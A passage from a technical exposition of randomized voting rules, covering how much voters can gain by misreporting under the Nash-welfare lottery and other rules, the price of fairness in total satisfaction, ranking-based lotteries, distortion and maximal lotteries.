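If lying can't be made unprofitable, the size of the profit matters. In 2026 Aziz and colleagues applied to fair mixing a measure from earlier research on markets. The incentive ratio of a rule f is the upper limit of

uᵢ(f(A₋ᵢ, A′ᵢ)) / uᵢ(f(A))

over all collections of ballots, all voters and all lies. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 3 would mean that some voter can come arbitrarily close to tripling their utility, but that no voter can do better than that.

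For most efficient or nearly efficient rules, the incentive ratio has no fixed limit. The example above multiplies the liar's utility by 24.5, and larger electorates allow larger factors. The fair utilitarian rule's ratio can reach at least (n − 5)/2 with n voters. The egalitarian rule's ratio can reach (m − 2)/2 with m outcomes, but never exceeds m, because an equal split over all outcomes already gives everyone 1/m. The Nash-welfare lottery has a ratio of only 2, so no lie can more than double a voter's utility, though some lies come arbitrarily close to doubling it as the numbers of voters and outcomes grow.

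The table compares the rules by their worst cases. The last two columns show the factor by which everyone's utility would have to grow to guarantee the standard, so 1 means the rule meets it.

| Rule | Incentive ratio | Efficiency | Average fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | grows at most like ∛n | grows like n |
| Nash-welfare lottery | 2 | 1 | 1 |
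| Egalitarian | grows like m | 1 | grows like m |
| Fair utilitarian | grows like n | 1 | grows like n |
| Maximum payment | grows like n | grows like ln n | 2 |

### Why a lie can at most double a voter's utility

The proof for the Nash-welfare lottery needs only the ratio bound from the previous section: if p is the lottery for some ballots and q is any other mixture, the ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) of all n voters sum to at most n. Let p be the lottery when voter i is honest, q the lottery when i lies, and r the lottery when i abstains. The argument of Aziz and colleagues, slightly simplified, has three steps.

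1. Voter i can't hurt the others much by turning up, whatever ballot i submits. Apply the ratio bound to the ballots that include the lie. The ratios uⱼ(r)/uⱼ(q) of the other n − 1 voters sum to at most n, so their average, and therefore their geometric mean, is at most n/(n − 1). Turned upside down, the geometric mean of uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(r) is at least (n − 1)/n.
2. Mixture r has the highest product of utilities for those n − 1 voters, so they do at least as well under r as under p, measured by the geometric mean. Together with the first step, the geometric mean of uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) is at least (n − 1)/n. The ordinary average is at least as large, so these ratios sum to at least (n − 1)²/n.
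3. By the ratio bound for the honest ballots, the ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) of all n voters sum to at most n. That leaves at most n − (n − 1)²/n for voter i.

The last expression equals 2 − 1/n. So a member of a committee of five can multiply their utility by at most 1.8, and the factor is below 2 for any number of voters.

The argument does not depend on approval ballots. Aziz and colleagues prove the ratio bound, and therefore the limit of 2, for any concave utility functions, so it also applies to voters who like some outcomes more than others and voters who prefer a blend. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof only if people really sort outcomes into two grades, so the Nash-welfare lottery's guarantee is weaker but more robust. It also extends to groups, since no group can more than double every member's utility by coordinating its lies.

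However, the bound limits only the liar's gain, not other voters' losses. In the five-voter proof, voter 3 lies under the Nash-welfare lottery and raises their own utility by 15 percent, from 0.87 to 1. The lie lowers voter 2's utility from 0.87 to 0.60.

### No fair and efficient rule is known to do better

Under the Nash-welfare lottery, a voter can come close to doubling their utility by free riding, which means leaving a popular outcome for others to support. Suppose twenty voters submit these ballots: one {x, y₁}, one {x, y₂}, one {x, y₃}, nine {x} and eight {y₁, y₂, y₃}. The lottery gives x 57 percent and each of the others about 14 percent, so the first voter's utility is 0.71. If that voter leaves out x, they appear to like only y₁. The eight voters who like all three y's don't care which of them is chosen, so the lottery moves all of the y's probability to y₁. Now x gets 55 percent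 and y₁ gets 45 percent, and the first voter's true utility is 1 because they like both. With more voters and more y's, the ratio of the voter's new utility to the old approaches 2.

Aziz and colleagues use this family of examples to show that every rule satisfying average fair share has an incentive ratio of at least 2. They prove the same lower bound for two other classes of rules.

One family consists of the rules that maximize a sum of f(uᵢ), where f is increasing with strictly diminishing returns. Although the utilitarian rule, where f is linear, is strategyproof, a voter can gain substantially by misreporting even when f is very close to a straight line, such as u^0.99. This happens, for example, with six voters whose ballots are {x, y₂, y₃}, {x, y₁, y₃}, {x, y₁, y₂}, {z, y₁, y₂, y₃}, {z} and {z}.

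Every outcome has three approvals, so the total utility is always 3. With any strictly diminishing returns, it is therefore best to give everyone exactly 1/2, which requires choosing x or z with equal probability. If the fourth voter leaves z out of their reported approvals, each of the first four voters reports liking all but one of x, y₁, y₂ and y₃. By symmetry, these four outcomes get equal probabilities. The fourth voter actually likes three of them and z, so their utility is at least 3/4, which is 1.5 times what it was. In larger versions of the example, the factor approaches 2, even if f is only slightly curved.

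The remaining class contains all rules, including the fair utilitarian rule, that are efficient, satisfy group fair share, treat all voters equally and all outcomes equally, and don't change their result when an outcome with probability zero is removed. These conditions are fairly mild, but the three classes don't cover every rule. An efficient rule that guarantees each voter only 1/n might still have a ratio below 2, as long as it doesn't maximize such a sum. Giving up efficiency makes it easy to lower the ratio. Mixing the Nash-welfare lottery with an equal chance of every outcome can bring it down to between 6/5 and 4/3, but the Nash-welfare lottery must then have so little weight that its other advantages are lost.

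### Lies in simulated elections

Worst cases may be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with ten outcomes and 10 to 100 voters. They generated 1,000 collections of ballots for each number of voters under each of three models:

- **Independent approvals.** Each voter approves each outcome with probability 0.3.
- **Spatial.** Voters and outcomes have random positions in a three-dimensional ball, and voters approve the outcomes near them.
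- **Shared ranking.** Each voter has a noisy copy of one common ranking and approves a random number of outcomes from the top.

For each collection, the simulations tested every possible lie by every voter and recorded the largest factor by which anyone could gain. With a hundred voters this can take about 100,000 runs of a rule, so no simulation used more voters. The table shows, for a hundred voters, how often at least one voter could gain by lying and the average of the largest factor.

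| Rule | Independent approvals | Spatial | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-welfare lottery | 100%, 1.12 | 100%, 1.18 | 100%, 1.11 |
| Egalitarian | 97%, 1.74 | 100%, 1.74 | 99%, 1.73 |
| Fair utilitarian | 92%, 1.17 | 75%, 1.14 | 70%, 1.10 |
| Maximum payment | 99%, 2.52 | 89%, 1.79 | 90%, 1.29 |

In simulations of the Nash-welfare lottery, some voter can almost always gain by lying, but the voter with the most to gain improves their utility by only 11 to 18 percent on average, and by at most 64 percent. Under the egalitarian rule, the best lie typically raises a voter's utility by almost three quarters. A voter can usually find an outcome they like that would get no probability, approve only that one, and still benefit if another outcome they like is chosen.

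The fair utilitarian rule resists manipulation far better than its worst case suggests. Voters gain from lying less often than under the Nash-welfare lottery, and their average gain is slightly smaller in two of the three models. But the largest gains are bigger, up to a factor of 7. The maximum payment rule is the least predictable, because a single ballot can change the order in which it handles the outcomes. This matters most when approvals are spread evenly, as in the model with independent approvals, where one voter could multiply their utility by 37 by lying.

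These figures assume a liar who knows all the other ballots and can test about a thousand false ones. Real voters rarely know that much, and Aziz and colleagues argue that the effort of finding a good lie may outweigh the gain. The free rider among the twenty voters above also takes a risk, because if a few other supporters of x do the same, x loses probability that all of them wanted it to have. The simulations don't measure that loss because they let only one voter lie at a time.

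## The cost of fair shares in total satisfaction

Giving a minority its share means sometimes choosing an outcome that fewer people like. With approval ballots, the sum of the voters' utilities is the expected number of voters who will like the outcome, and its highest possible value is the number of approvals of the most popular outcome. The price of fairness compares the two:

total utility of the fair mixture / approvals of the most popular outcome.

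Despite the name, a higher price is better, and a price of 100 percent means that fairness does not reduce total satisfaction. When several mixtures meet a standard, the price is calculated from the one with the highest total. On the clinic committee, the most popular site has three approvals, and the conditional utilitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery both reach a total of 2.6, or 87 percent. With sixty voters for x and forty for y, proportional chances give 0.6 · 60 + 0.4 · 40 = 52 out of a possible 60, which is also 87 percent.

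### When fairness is expensive

The loss can be much larger. Suppose that 10 of 100 voters like only x, and each of the other 90 likes only a different outcome that no one else likes. Individual fair share requires a probability of at least 1/100 for each of those 90 outcomes, which leaves at most 10 percent for x. With 10 percent on x, its supporters contribute 10 · 0.1 = 1 to total satisfaction, and the other voters contribute 90 · 0.01 = 0.9. The total is 1.9, which is 19 percent of the 10 that choosing x with certainty would give.

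Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, use examples of this kind to prove a general limit. Suppose k voters like only x, and k² others each like only an outcome of their own. Individual fair share leaves at most 1/(k + 1) for x, so the total is at most 2k/(k + 1), and the price is at most 2/(k + 1). With m = k² + 1 outcomes, this is less than 2/√m. The price is 18 percent with 101 outcomes and 2 percent with 10,001. The conflict is sharpest here because each voter likes only one outcome, so no outcome can satisfy two camps.

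### Why stronger standards cost no more

In the worst case, average fair share reduces total satisfaction no more than individual fair share does, even though it protects groups as well as individuals. This is because a guarantee to groups also sets a minimum for the total.

Take any mixture that meets average fair share, and let a₁ be the number of voters who like the most popular outcome. Together they have utility of at least a₁²/n. Set those voters aside, find the outcome that most of the remaining voters like, and let a₂ be their number. They have at least a₂²/n. Continuing until no voters are left gives

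total utility ≥ (a₁² + a₂² + …)/n.

The highest possible total is a₁, the number of voters who like the most popular outcome. Under fair shares, the first group alone contributes a fraction a₁/n of this total, so fair shares always keep at least that fraction. They can lose more than half of the total only if no outcome has majority support.

The sum of squares is smallest, relative to a₁, when the voters outside the first group are spread evenly over the other outcomes. Working out the least favorable size for the first group gives a price of at least

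2/(√m + 1).

This is 83 percent with two outcomes, 67 percent with four, 50 percent with nine and 18 percent with a hundred. (Michorzewski and colleagues simplify it to the slightly lower 2/√m − 2/m.) Individual fair share can reduce total satisfaction just as much. If eleven voters like x and 99 others each like only their own outcome, it allows a total satisfaction of at most 2 out of a possible 11, exactly the figure for a hundred outcomes.

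Core fair share gives a similar floor, about half as high, because it guarantees groups at least half of what average fair share does. Group fair share alone gives no such floor. In the earlier example of private projects, it permits a total of 1 when n is possible. But the conditional utilitarian rule has at least as high a total as any mixture that meets group fair share, including the Nash-welfare lottery, so the floor of 2/(√m + 1) applies to both rules.

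Other rules have different worst cases:

- The egalitarian rule guarantees only 1/m. If a thousand voters like x and nine others each like a different outcome, it gives all ten outcomes the same probability, and the total is about 101 instead of 1,000.
- Choosing at random among the drawn voter's liked outcomes can leave a fraction of only about 3/m^(2/3).
- Setting probabilities in proportion to approvals has the same floor as the Nash-welfare lottery, although it meets none of the fairness standards.

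The square root also appears when voters divide a budget. In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) study voters who each report an ideal division. Their fairness standard requires proportional shares only when every voter wants the whole budget spent on a single project. With m projects, the share of the highest possible total satisfaction kept in the worst case is again exactly 2/(√m + 1). With n voters, it is at least (2√n − 1)/n, which is 19 percent for a hundred voters, as in the example above. Adding either strategyproofness or a stronger form of proportionality does not lower the worst-case share, but a rule that treats all projects alike cannot have both.

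### Rules between the utilitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery

A group that finds this price too high can accept weaker guarantees. One way is to maximize the sum of uᵢ^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the utilitarian rule, and as α approaches 0 the result approaches the Nash-welfare lottery. For the hundred voters above, the rules give these results:

| α | Probability of x | Probability of each other outcome | Total utility |
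|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Nash-welfare lottery) | 10% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 1/4 | 19% | 0.9% | 2.7 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 53% | 0.5% | 5.7 |
| 3/4 | 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| 1 (utilitarian rule) | 100% | 0 | 10 |

With the square root, the total triples, while each of the ninety keeps about half of their fair share. At α = 3/4, they keep almost none of it.

Michorzewski and colleagues prove that if a fraction s of the voters all like some outcome, such rules give them an average utility of at least s^(1/(1−α)), whereas average fair share would require s. With the square root, this bound is s², so smaller groups are guaranteed a smaller part of their fair share. Half of the electorate is guaranteed at least 1/4, which is half of its fair share, but a tenth of the electorate is guaranteed only 1/100, which is a tenth of its fair share.

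In return, the worst-case fraction of the maximum total satisfaction rises from the order of 1/√m to at least the order of 1/m^((1−α)/(2−α)), which is 1/∛m for the square root. The proof has little practical use, because its bound for the square root, 1/(2∛m), exceeds the floor for the Nash-welfare lottery only when there are about 4,000 outcomes or more. The table suggests that the real gain can appear with far fewer outcomes.

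A simpler compromise is to split the probability between the utilitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery. If each gets half, x gets 55 percent in the example and the total is 5.95. Every voter, in every electorate, then keeps at least half the utility that the Nash-welfare lottery would give them, so the protection of small groups weakens no faster than that of large ones. However, the combined lottery may be inefficient, whereas a lottery that maximizes a sum of uᵢ^α never is.

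### Simulated electorates

Worst cases may be rare, so Michorzewski and colleagues also measured the price for random ballots. For each of 224 combinations of 10 to 1,000 voters and 2 to 100 outcomes, they drew 500 collections of ballots under each of three models. The models resemble those in the simulations of lying, except that the spatial model places positions in a square, and the model in which voters copy a common ranking has three such rankings instead of one. The table shows the average price for 1,000 voters and ten outcomes, with the lowest of the 500 results in parentheses.

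| Rule | Spatial | Independent approvals | Three rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 92% (73%) | 99% (96%) | 97% (94%) |
| Nash-welfare lottery | 86% (67%) | 97% (91%) | 91% (86%) |
| Random choice among the drawn voter's likes | 76% (59%) | 97% (91%) | 85% (71%) |
| In proportion to approvals | 76% (59%) | 97% (91%) | 84% (67%) |
| Egalitarian | 72% (49%) | 97% (90%) | 82% (57%) |

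With fifty outcomes, the averages for the first two rules change by at most one percentage point, although the theoretical floor drops from 48 to 25 percent. The conditional utilitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery have the same worst-case floor, but the conditional utilitarian rule consistently does better on average.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues simulated much smaller groups. They used 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 voters and 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 outcomes, and drew 100 random collections of ballots for each combination. Depending on the combination, the Nash-welfare lottery averaged 88 to 98 percent of the highest total, and its lowest single result was about 70 percent. The conditional utilitarian rule averaged 91 to more than 99 percent and never fell below 73 percent. The egalitarian rule once fell to 36 percent, with seven voters and seven outcomes. If a mixture reaches 73 percent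 of the highest total, no other mixture can multiply everyone's utility by more than 1.37. The conditional utilitarian rule's minimum therefore also limits its other kind of waste, described earlier.

### What random ballots leave out

The design of the larger simulations nearly rules out a large loss of total satisfaction. The number of outcomes each voter approves is drawn uniformly between one and all of them, so with ten outcomes the average voter approves 55 percent. A majority of voters then almost certainly approves the most popular outcome. As shown above, this alone keeps total satisfaction above half of the maximum under both the conditional utilitarian rule and the Nash-welfare lottery. An electorate in which most people approve only one or two outcomes out of fifty would be a harder test.

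Independent approvals are the least informative case for measuring the cost of fair shares. Each outcome has about 550 supporters among 1,000 voters, and the most popular one has only about 20 more, so a uniform draw that ignored the ballots would reach more than 96 percent of the highest total. Independent ballots also contain no groups that share several preferences, as real minorities often do because of where they live or what language they speak.

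Real approval ballots are scarce, so *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) uses ballots from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a city should fund. The only other large collections it identifies come from two blockchains and were too big for its experiments. Aziz and colleagues report that, in some participatory budgeting data, Fain, Goel and Munagala found mixtures that met core fair share and often also achieved the highest total satisfaction.

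*Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (Baychkov, Brill and Utke, 2026) offers broader evidence from 313 real elections. A greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes, first spends part of the budget. The Method of Equal Shares then spends what it can of the rest. It gives each voter an equal part of the money and lets supporters buy projects together. Violations of a proportionality standard became clearly more common only when the greedy rule controlled at least 80 percent of the budget, and even the greedy rule alone met the standard in most elections.

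This suggests that popularity and proportionality conflict less in real cities than in the worst cases. But a city funds many projects, so it can include a minority's favorite without displacing the majority's. A group that must choose a single clinic site can't choose both favorites.

### Whether the total is the right measure

The best argument for judging rules by total utility comes from imagining someone who doesn't yet know which voter they will be. In the example with 100 voters, that person has a 10 percent chance of liking the result if x is certain to be chosen, and a 1.9 percent chance under the fair mixture. Anyone who cared only about that chance would choose x.

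However, the ninety voters who dislike x know who they are. Moving one percentage point of probability from one of their outcomes to x raises the total by 0.09, because ten people gain 0.01 each and one person loses 0.01. That person loses their entire chance of an outcome they like. This loss counts the same in the total as an equal loss to someone who was almost certain to be satisfied.

A smaller example from Michorzewski and colleagues has the ballots {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. The conditional utilitarian rule achieves 92 percent of the highest possible total utility, and the Nash-welfare lottery 88 percent. Compared with the conditional utilitarian rule, the lottery lowers the utility of each of the first three voters from 0.83 to 0.75 and raises the fourth's from 0.25 to 0.375. Whether those four percentage points are a loss depends on how much extra weight a gain to the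 worst-off voter should get.

Tang and colleagues measure the price by the lowest utility instead of the total. By that measure individual fair share costs nothing, since the egalitarian rule meets it. Every stronger standard can reduce the lowest utility to 2/n of the best possible, and the utilitarian rule can reduce it to zero. The two measures can reverse the verdict on the same proportional mixture:

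| Electorate | Share of the highest total | Share of the highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 voters for x, 90 with an outcome of their own | 19% | 91% |
| 99 voters for x, 1 for y | 99% | 2% |

In the second case, giving x and y equal chances would raise the lone voter's utility from 0.01 to 0.5 but lower the utility of the other ninety-nine. Proportional shares look bad in the first case if we count only total utility, and in the second if we count only the worst-off voter's utility.

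The product of utilities is a third possible measure, and the Nash-welfare lottery scores 100 percent on it by definition. A comparison based on the sum favors the utilitarian rule in the same way. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which looks for cases where the product and the sum lead to different choices, notes that most attempts to combine people's values in AI use a form of the sum or a simple majority vote.

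## Lotteries based on rankings and strengths of preference

An approval ballot doesn't record which approved outcome a voter prefers or by how much, and the voter has to decide how good an outcome must be to approve it. Sometimes two grades do describe a voter's preferences accurately. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) mentions a project leader who only cares whether a budget is large enough to complete the project. But approval ballots are usually defended as easy to fill in, which is not evidence that most preferences have only two levels.

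In *Portioning using ordinal preferences*, Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023) constructed 22 rankings of five parties, roughly consistent with surveys from the 2017 French elections. The table gives the Nash-welfare lottery if every voter approves their top one, two or three parties, and shows how much the lottery can depend on where voters draw the line between approval and disapproval.

| Approvals per voter | La France Insoumise (left) | Parti Socialiste (center-left) | La République en Marche (center-right) | Les Républicains (right) | Rassemblement National (far right) |
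|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 8% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14% | 71% | 14% | 0 |

The rankings are the same in every row, yet the center-right party gets 27, 8 or 71 percent. Real voters would not all approve the same number of parties, so these figures overstate the problem, but they suggest that a more detailed ballot could be worth the effort.

### Comparing lotteries by rankings alone

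If a voter ranks x over y over z, the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer y for certain or a coin toss between x and z. But it does settle some comparisons. If a voter ranks the outcomes x₁, x₂, and so on down to the last, a mixture p stochastically dominates q for that voter when

p(x₁) + … + p(x_k) ≥ q(x₁) + … + q(x_k) for every k.

Each of these sums is the utility the voter would have if they approved exactly their top k outcomes. A dominating mixture is therefore at least as good wherever the voter would draw the line. It is also at least as good for every strength of preference that fits the ranking. With m outcomes, the voter's expected utility equals u(x_m) plus

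the sum of (u(x_k) − u(x_{k+1})) · (the probability of the top k outcomes) over all k < m,

and none of the gaps u(x_k) − u(x_{k+1}) is negative. Gibbard's theorem relies on the same comparison.

### Scoring the ranks

Airiau and colleagues turn rankings into utilities by giving each rank a fixed score. With five outcomes, the Borda scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A voter's utility is the average score of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rule then picks the probabilities that maximize the sum, the minimum or the product of these utilities.

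In their example, five employees vote on which of five charities should get the company's annual donation. Three rank the charities a, b, c, d, e, from best to worst. The fourth ranks them e, b, c, d, a, and the fifth ranks them c, a, e, d, b.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| In proportion to Borda scores | 30% | 24% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
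| Highest sum of Borda utilities | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest minimum | 0 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Highest product | 45.7% | 28.6% | 25.7% | 0 | 0 |

Random dictatorship gives b no chance, although four of the five employees rank it second. Choosing in proportion to the scores wastes a 10 percent chance on d, which everyone ranks below c. The minimum rule gives every employee a utility of 2.4, but it gives no chance to the favorite of three of them. The product rule gives those three employees 3.2 each, the fourth about 1.37 and the fifth 2.4. Its optimality condition is the same as for approval ballots, with scores in place of approvals. For every outcome, the voters' scores divided by their utilities must sum to at most n. For a, the sum is 3 · 4/3.2 + 0 + 3/2.4 = 5.

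With scores that fall at every rank and end at 0, such as Borda scores, the minimum rule and the product rule are both efficient, meaning that no other mixture stochastically dominates theirs for every voter. Both also keep the probability of a voter's last choice at or below 1 − 1/n. The product rule's mixture is also in the "SD-core", which means that no group S can use |S|/n of the probability in a way that stochastically dominates the chosen mixture for all its members, if each member counts the rest as going to their last choice. The proof is the same as for core fair share.

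This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a group has an objection only if its members would gain, or at least not lose, for all utilities that fit their rankings. The three employees who agree control 60 percent of the probability and could put it all on a, which gets only 45.7 percent. But the total for their top two charities would then drop from 74.3 to 60 percent, so they have no objection under this definition. They would still have good reason to complain if they cared only about a.

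Fixed scores can also give voters a reason to lie. Suppose three voters rank a over b over c and a fourth ranks b over a over c. The product rule with Borda scores chooses a for certain. If the fourth voter moves a to last place, a and b each get a 1/2 chance. Random dictatorship would give b a 1/4 chance either way. Of the ten rules that Airiau and colleagues compare, only random dictatorship has all the properties they list, including the SD-core, efficiency and strategyproofness, but they consider it a major drawback that the rule ignores second choices.

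### Sharing fairly when utilities are unknown

Ebadian and colleagues don't assign scores. They assume that voters have utilities the rule can't see, and look for a lottery that is nearly fair whatever those utilities are. If the utilities were known, the Nash-welfare lottery p would satisfy

(1/n) · (the sum of uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(p) over all voters) ≤ 1 for every outcome x.

For a lottery based on rankings, the aim is to keep this average below a small number α, which also limits the factor by which any group could gain by acting alone.

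A ranking-based rule can't always achieve α = 1. For example, three voters might rank the outcomes abc, bac and acb. If each cares only about their first choice, core fair share requires a probability of 2/3 on a and 1/3 on b. But if the second voter is indifferent among all three outcomes, moving everything to a helps the other two and hurts nobody. A ranking-based rule must choose the same lottery in both cases because the rankings are the same.

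The worst case has a simple form. A voter's utility is at least uᵢ(x) times the probability of x and everything they rank above it, and it is no more than that if they like exactly those outcomes, all equally. The hardest utilities are therefore approval preferences with an unknown dividing line, and the smallest α that a lottery guarantees is the largest value, over all outcomes x, of

(1/n) · (the sum over all voters of 1/(the probability of x and everything the voter ranks above it)).

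For the three voters, random dictatorship gives α = 5/3. The best lottery chooses a with about 59 percent probability and b with about 41 percent, which lowers α to 1.47.

With m outcomes, some lottery always achieves α ≤ 2(1 + ln(2m)). The proof treats the problem as a game between the rule and an opponent who picks x. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to any lottery z that the opponent might use to pick x. One such reply is to follow z half the time and otherwise choose among all outcomes at random. Take a single voter, and let T_k be the probability that this reply gives to their top k outcomes. The voter's average contribution is then at most

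2 · (the sum of (T_k − T_{k−1})/T_k over all k) ≤ 2(1 + ln(1/T₁)) ≤ 2(1 + ln(2m)),

because T₁ is at least 1/(2m).

For a hundred outcomes the bound is 12.6. No rule can guarantee less than ½ log₂ m, or 3.3, so the bound grows at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Random dictatorship can do much worse. If 99 voters have different favorites and all rank the same outcome second, random dictatorship never chooses that outcome, even though they may like it as much as their favorites. Each voter then gets 1/99 of what they could have had. Part of this loss is unavoidable if voters are never to gain by lying, since α must grow at least like √m under any such strategyproof rule.

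### Distortion

The same approach works for total utility. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best outcome / expected total utility under the rule

over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. Some limit on the utilities is necessary, because a few voters might otherwise care a million times more than the rest. The usual assumption is that each voter's utilities sum to 1.

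Distortion can be large even if everyone has approval preferences. Suppose each of a hundred voters has a different favorite, and each group of ten shares a second choice. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten shared outcomes a probability of 10 percent or less. If the voters who share that outcome like it as much as their favorites, and everyone else likes only their favorite, it has ten supporters and every other outcome has at most one. The lottery's expected total is then at most 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.9, while choosing the shared outcome for certain would give 10.

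Earlier work had shown that the best distortion a rule can guarantee without chance grows like m², and that no lottery can guarantee distortion below about √m/2. Ebadian and colleagues found a lottery rule whose distortion stays below 2√m. Half the time, the rule picks at random from all outcomes. Otherwise, it uses a "stable lottery" to draw a shortlist of √m outcomes and picks one of them at random. In a stable lottery, for every outcome x, fewer than n/√m voters on average prefer x to everything on the shortlist.

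To see why this works, let W be the total utility of the best outcome, x. On average, fewer than n/√m voters prefer x to everything on the list, and each of them loses at most 1. The listed outcomes together therefore have an expected total utility of at least W − n/√m, so picking one of the √m at random gives at least W/√m − n/m. Picking at random from all outcomes gives at least n/m, which makes up the difference. The rule uses each method half the time, so its expected total is at least W/(2√m). Although the rule is meant to raise total utility, it relies on representing groups fairly, because a large group whose favorites it neglects may be the one that cares most.

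These bounds are of little use for a choice among three or four outcomes. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed exact values using a proof that the worst case always occurs when each voter divides their utility equally among their top few outcomes.

| Distortion with m outcomes | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, best scores found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
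| Random dictatorship | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Chances in proportion to scores, best scores | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No lottery can guarantee less than | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

With three outcomes, the best scores for a proportional lottery are about 0.78 for first place, 0.19 for second and 0.03 for third, so the lottery is mostly a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof, but an outcome that everyone ranks last still wins about 3 percent of the time.

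### Maximal lotteries

Many randomized voting rules are not meant to share anything. A prominent example is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras considered in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. Let M(x, y) be the fraction of voters who prefer x to y minus the fraction who prefer y to x. A mixture p is a maximal lottery if

the sum of p(x) · M(x, y) over all outcomes x ≥ 0 for every outcome y.

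For any outcome y, on average at least as many voters prefer the outcome drawn from the lottery p to y as prefer y to it. Such a lottery always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name an outcome and the player whose outcome fewer voters prefer pays the other the difference in votes.

Suppose nine voters must choose among three outcomes. Four rank them abc, three bca and two cab. Outcome a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4, so whichever outcome is chosen, a majority prefers another. As fractions of the nine voters, the margins are 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9. In a cycle like this, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 5/9, b gets 1/9 and c gets 3/9. The lottery's expected margin against b is 5/9 · 3/9 from a minus 3/9 · 5/9 from c, which is zero. It is also zero against a and c.

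Random dictatorship would give a, b and c probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Under the maximal lottery, b gets less than c although more voters rank it first. If one of the three bca voters swaps their lower two choices, a beats c by 5 to 4 as well as b by 6 to 3, and a's probability jumps to 1.

An outcome that beats every other in this way is called a Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that a maximal lottery picks at random only if there is no Condorcet winner. Most studies of real political elections find that there is one. In simulations with 15 voters and spatial preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three outcomes and 59 percent with fifty. Even when there is none, the lottery typically involves only a few outcomes.

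The argument for maximal lotteries is that they are consistent. Brandl and colleagues prove that no other rule meets two conditions. The first is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, the earlier condition on merging electorates that agree. The second is that adding variants of one outcome must not change the chances of the other outcomes, and the variants must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. Random dictatorship meets the first condition but not all of the second. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves a similar result with a weaker condition on variants, but also requires that an outcome no majority opposes in any two-way vote be an acceptable choice. Nash learning from human feedback, an AI training method covered in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), also uses pairwise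 preferences directly.

Maximal lotteries use chance only to resolve ties and cycles, so they do not help a permanent minority. With sixty voters for x and forty for y, the maximal lottery chooses x every time. Brandl and colleagues suggest using it for a group of coworkers who choose a lunch place every day, but if one place beats each of the others in a majority vote, they will eat there every day. Airiau and colleagues consider such a rule unnecessarily unfair for dividing a budget.

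### Numerical utilities

Voters could also state their strengths of preference as numbers. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, show that a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each voter faces personal prices, is always in the core. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one under a broad set of utility functions, including some with diminishing returns. In a lottery, a voter's utility is an average weighted by probabilities, so the Nash-welfare lottery is in the core by the same argument as for approval ballots.

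Under a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities, voters can gain influence by reporting larger numbers. If one of the forty voters for y reports a utility of 100 instead of 1, y's total becomes 139, against 60 for x. Capping reports at 1 prevents this, but voters still have reason to push their reports to the two ends of the scale, which makes them resemble approval ballots. The Nash-welfare lottery does not change when a voter multiplies all their numbers by 100, because the product of utilities for every lottery also grows by a factor of 100. The rule therefore does not require anyone to decide whether one person's 5 means as much as another's.

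But the choice of zero point affects the result. Suppose one voter values x at 1 and y at 0, while another values y at 1 and x at 1/2. If x has probability p, the product of their utilities is p(1 − p/2), which is largest at p = 1. The second voter then gets a utility of 1/2. By falsely reporting 0 for x, this voter would get an even chance of each outcome and a true utility of 3/4. That is 1.5 times as much, which for two voters equals the limit of 2 − 1/n that Aziz and colleagues proved. The first voter's utility would fall from 1 to 1/2.

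Another approach is to have each voter propose a complete division, such as 70 percent of the time for one activity and 30 percent for another. A ranking would be the same for this proposal as for one of 51 and 49 percent. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of combining such proposals and finds that averaging them does best on fairness. If the group can choose only one indivisible outcome, a voter who maximizes expected utility would propose 100 percent for their favorite, and the average is then the same as random dictatorship. When voters want a blend, averaging rewards exaggeration. If two of three voters want to give an activity 40 percent of the time and the third wants 60, honest proposals produce about 47 percent, but the third voter can get exactly 60 by asking for 100.

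## Compromise outcomes and lotteries used as a fallback

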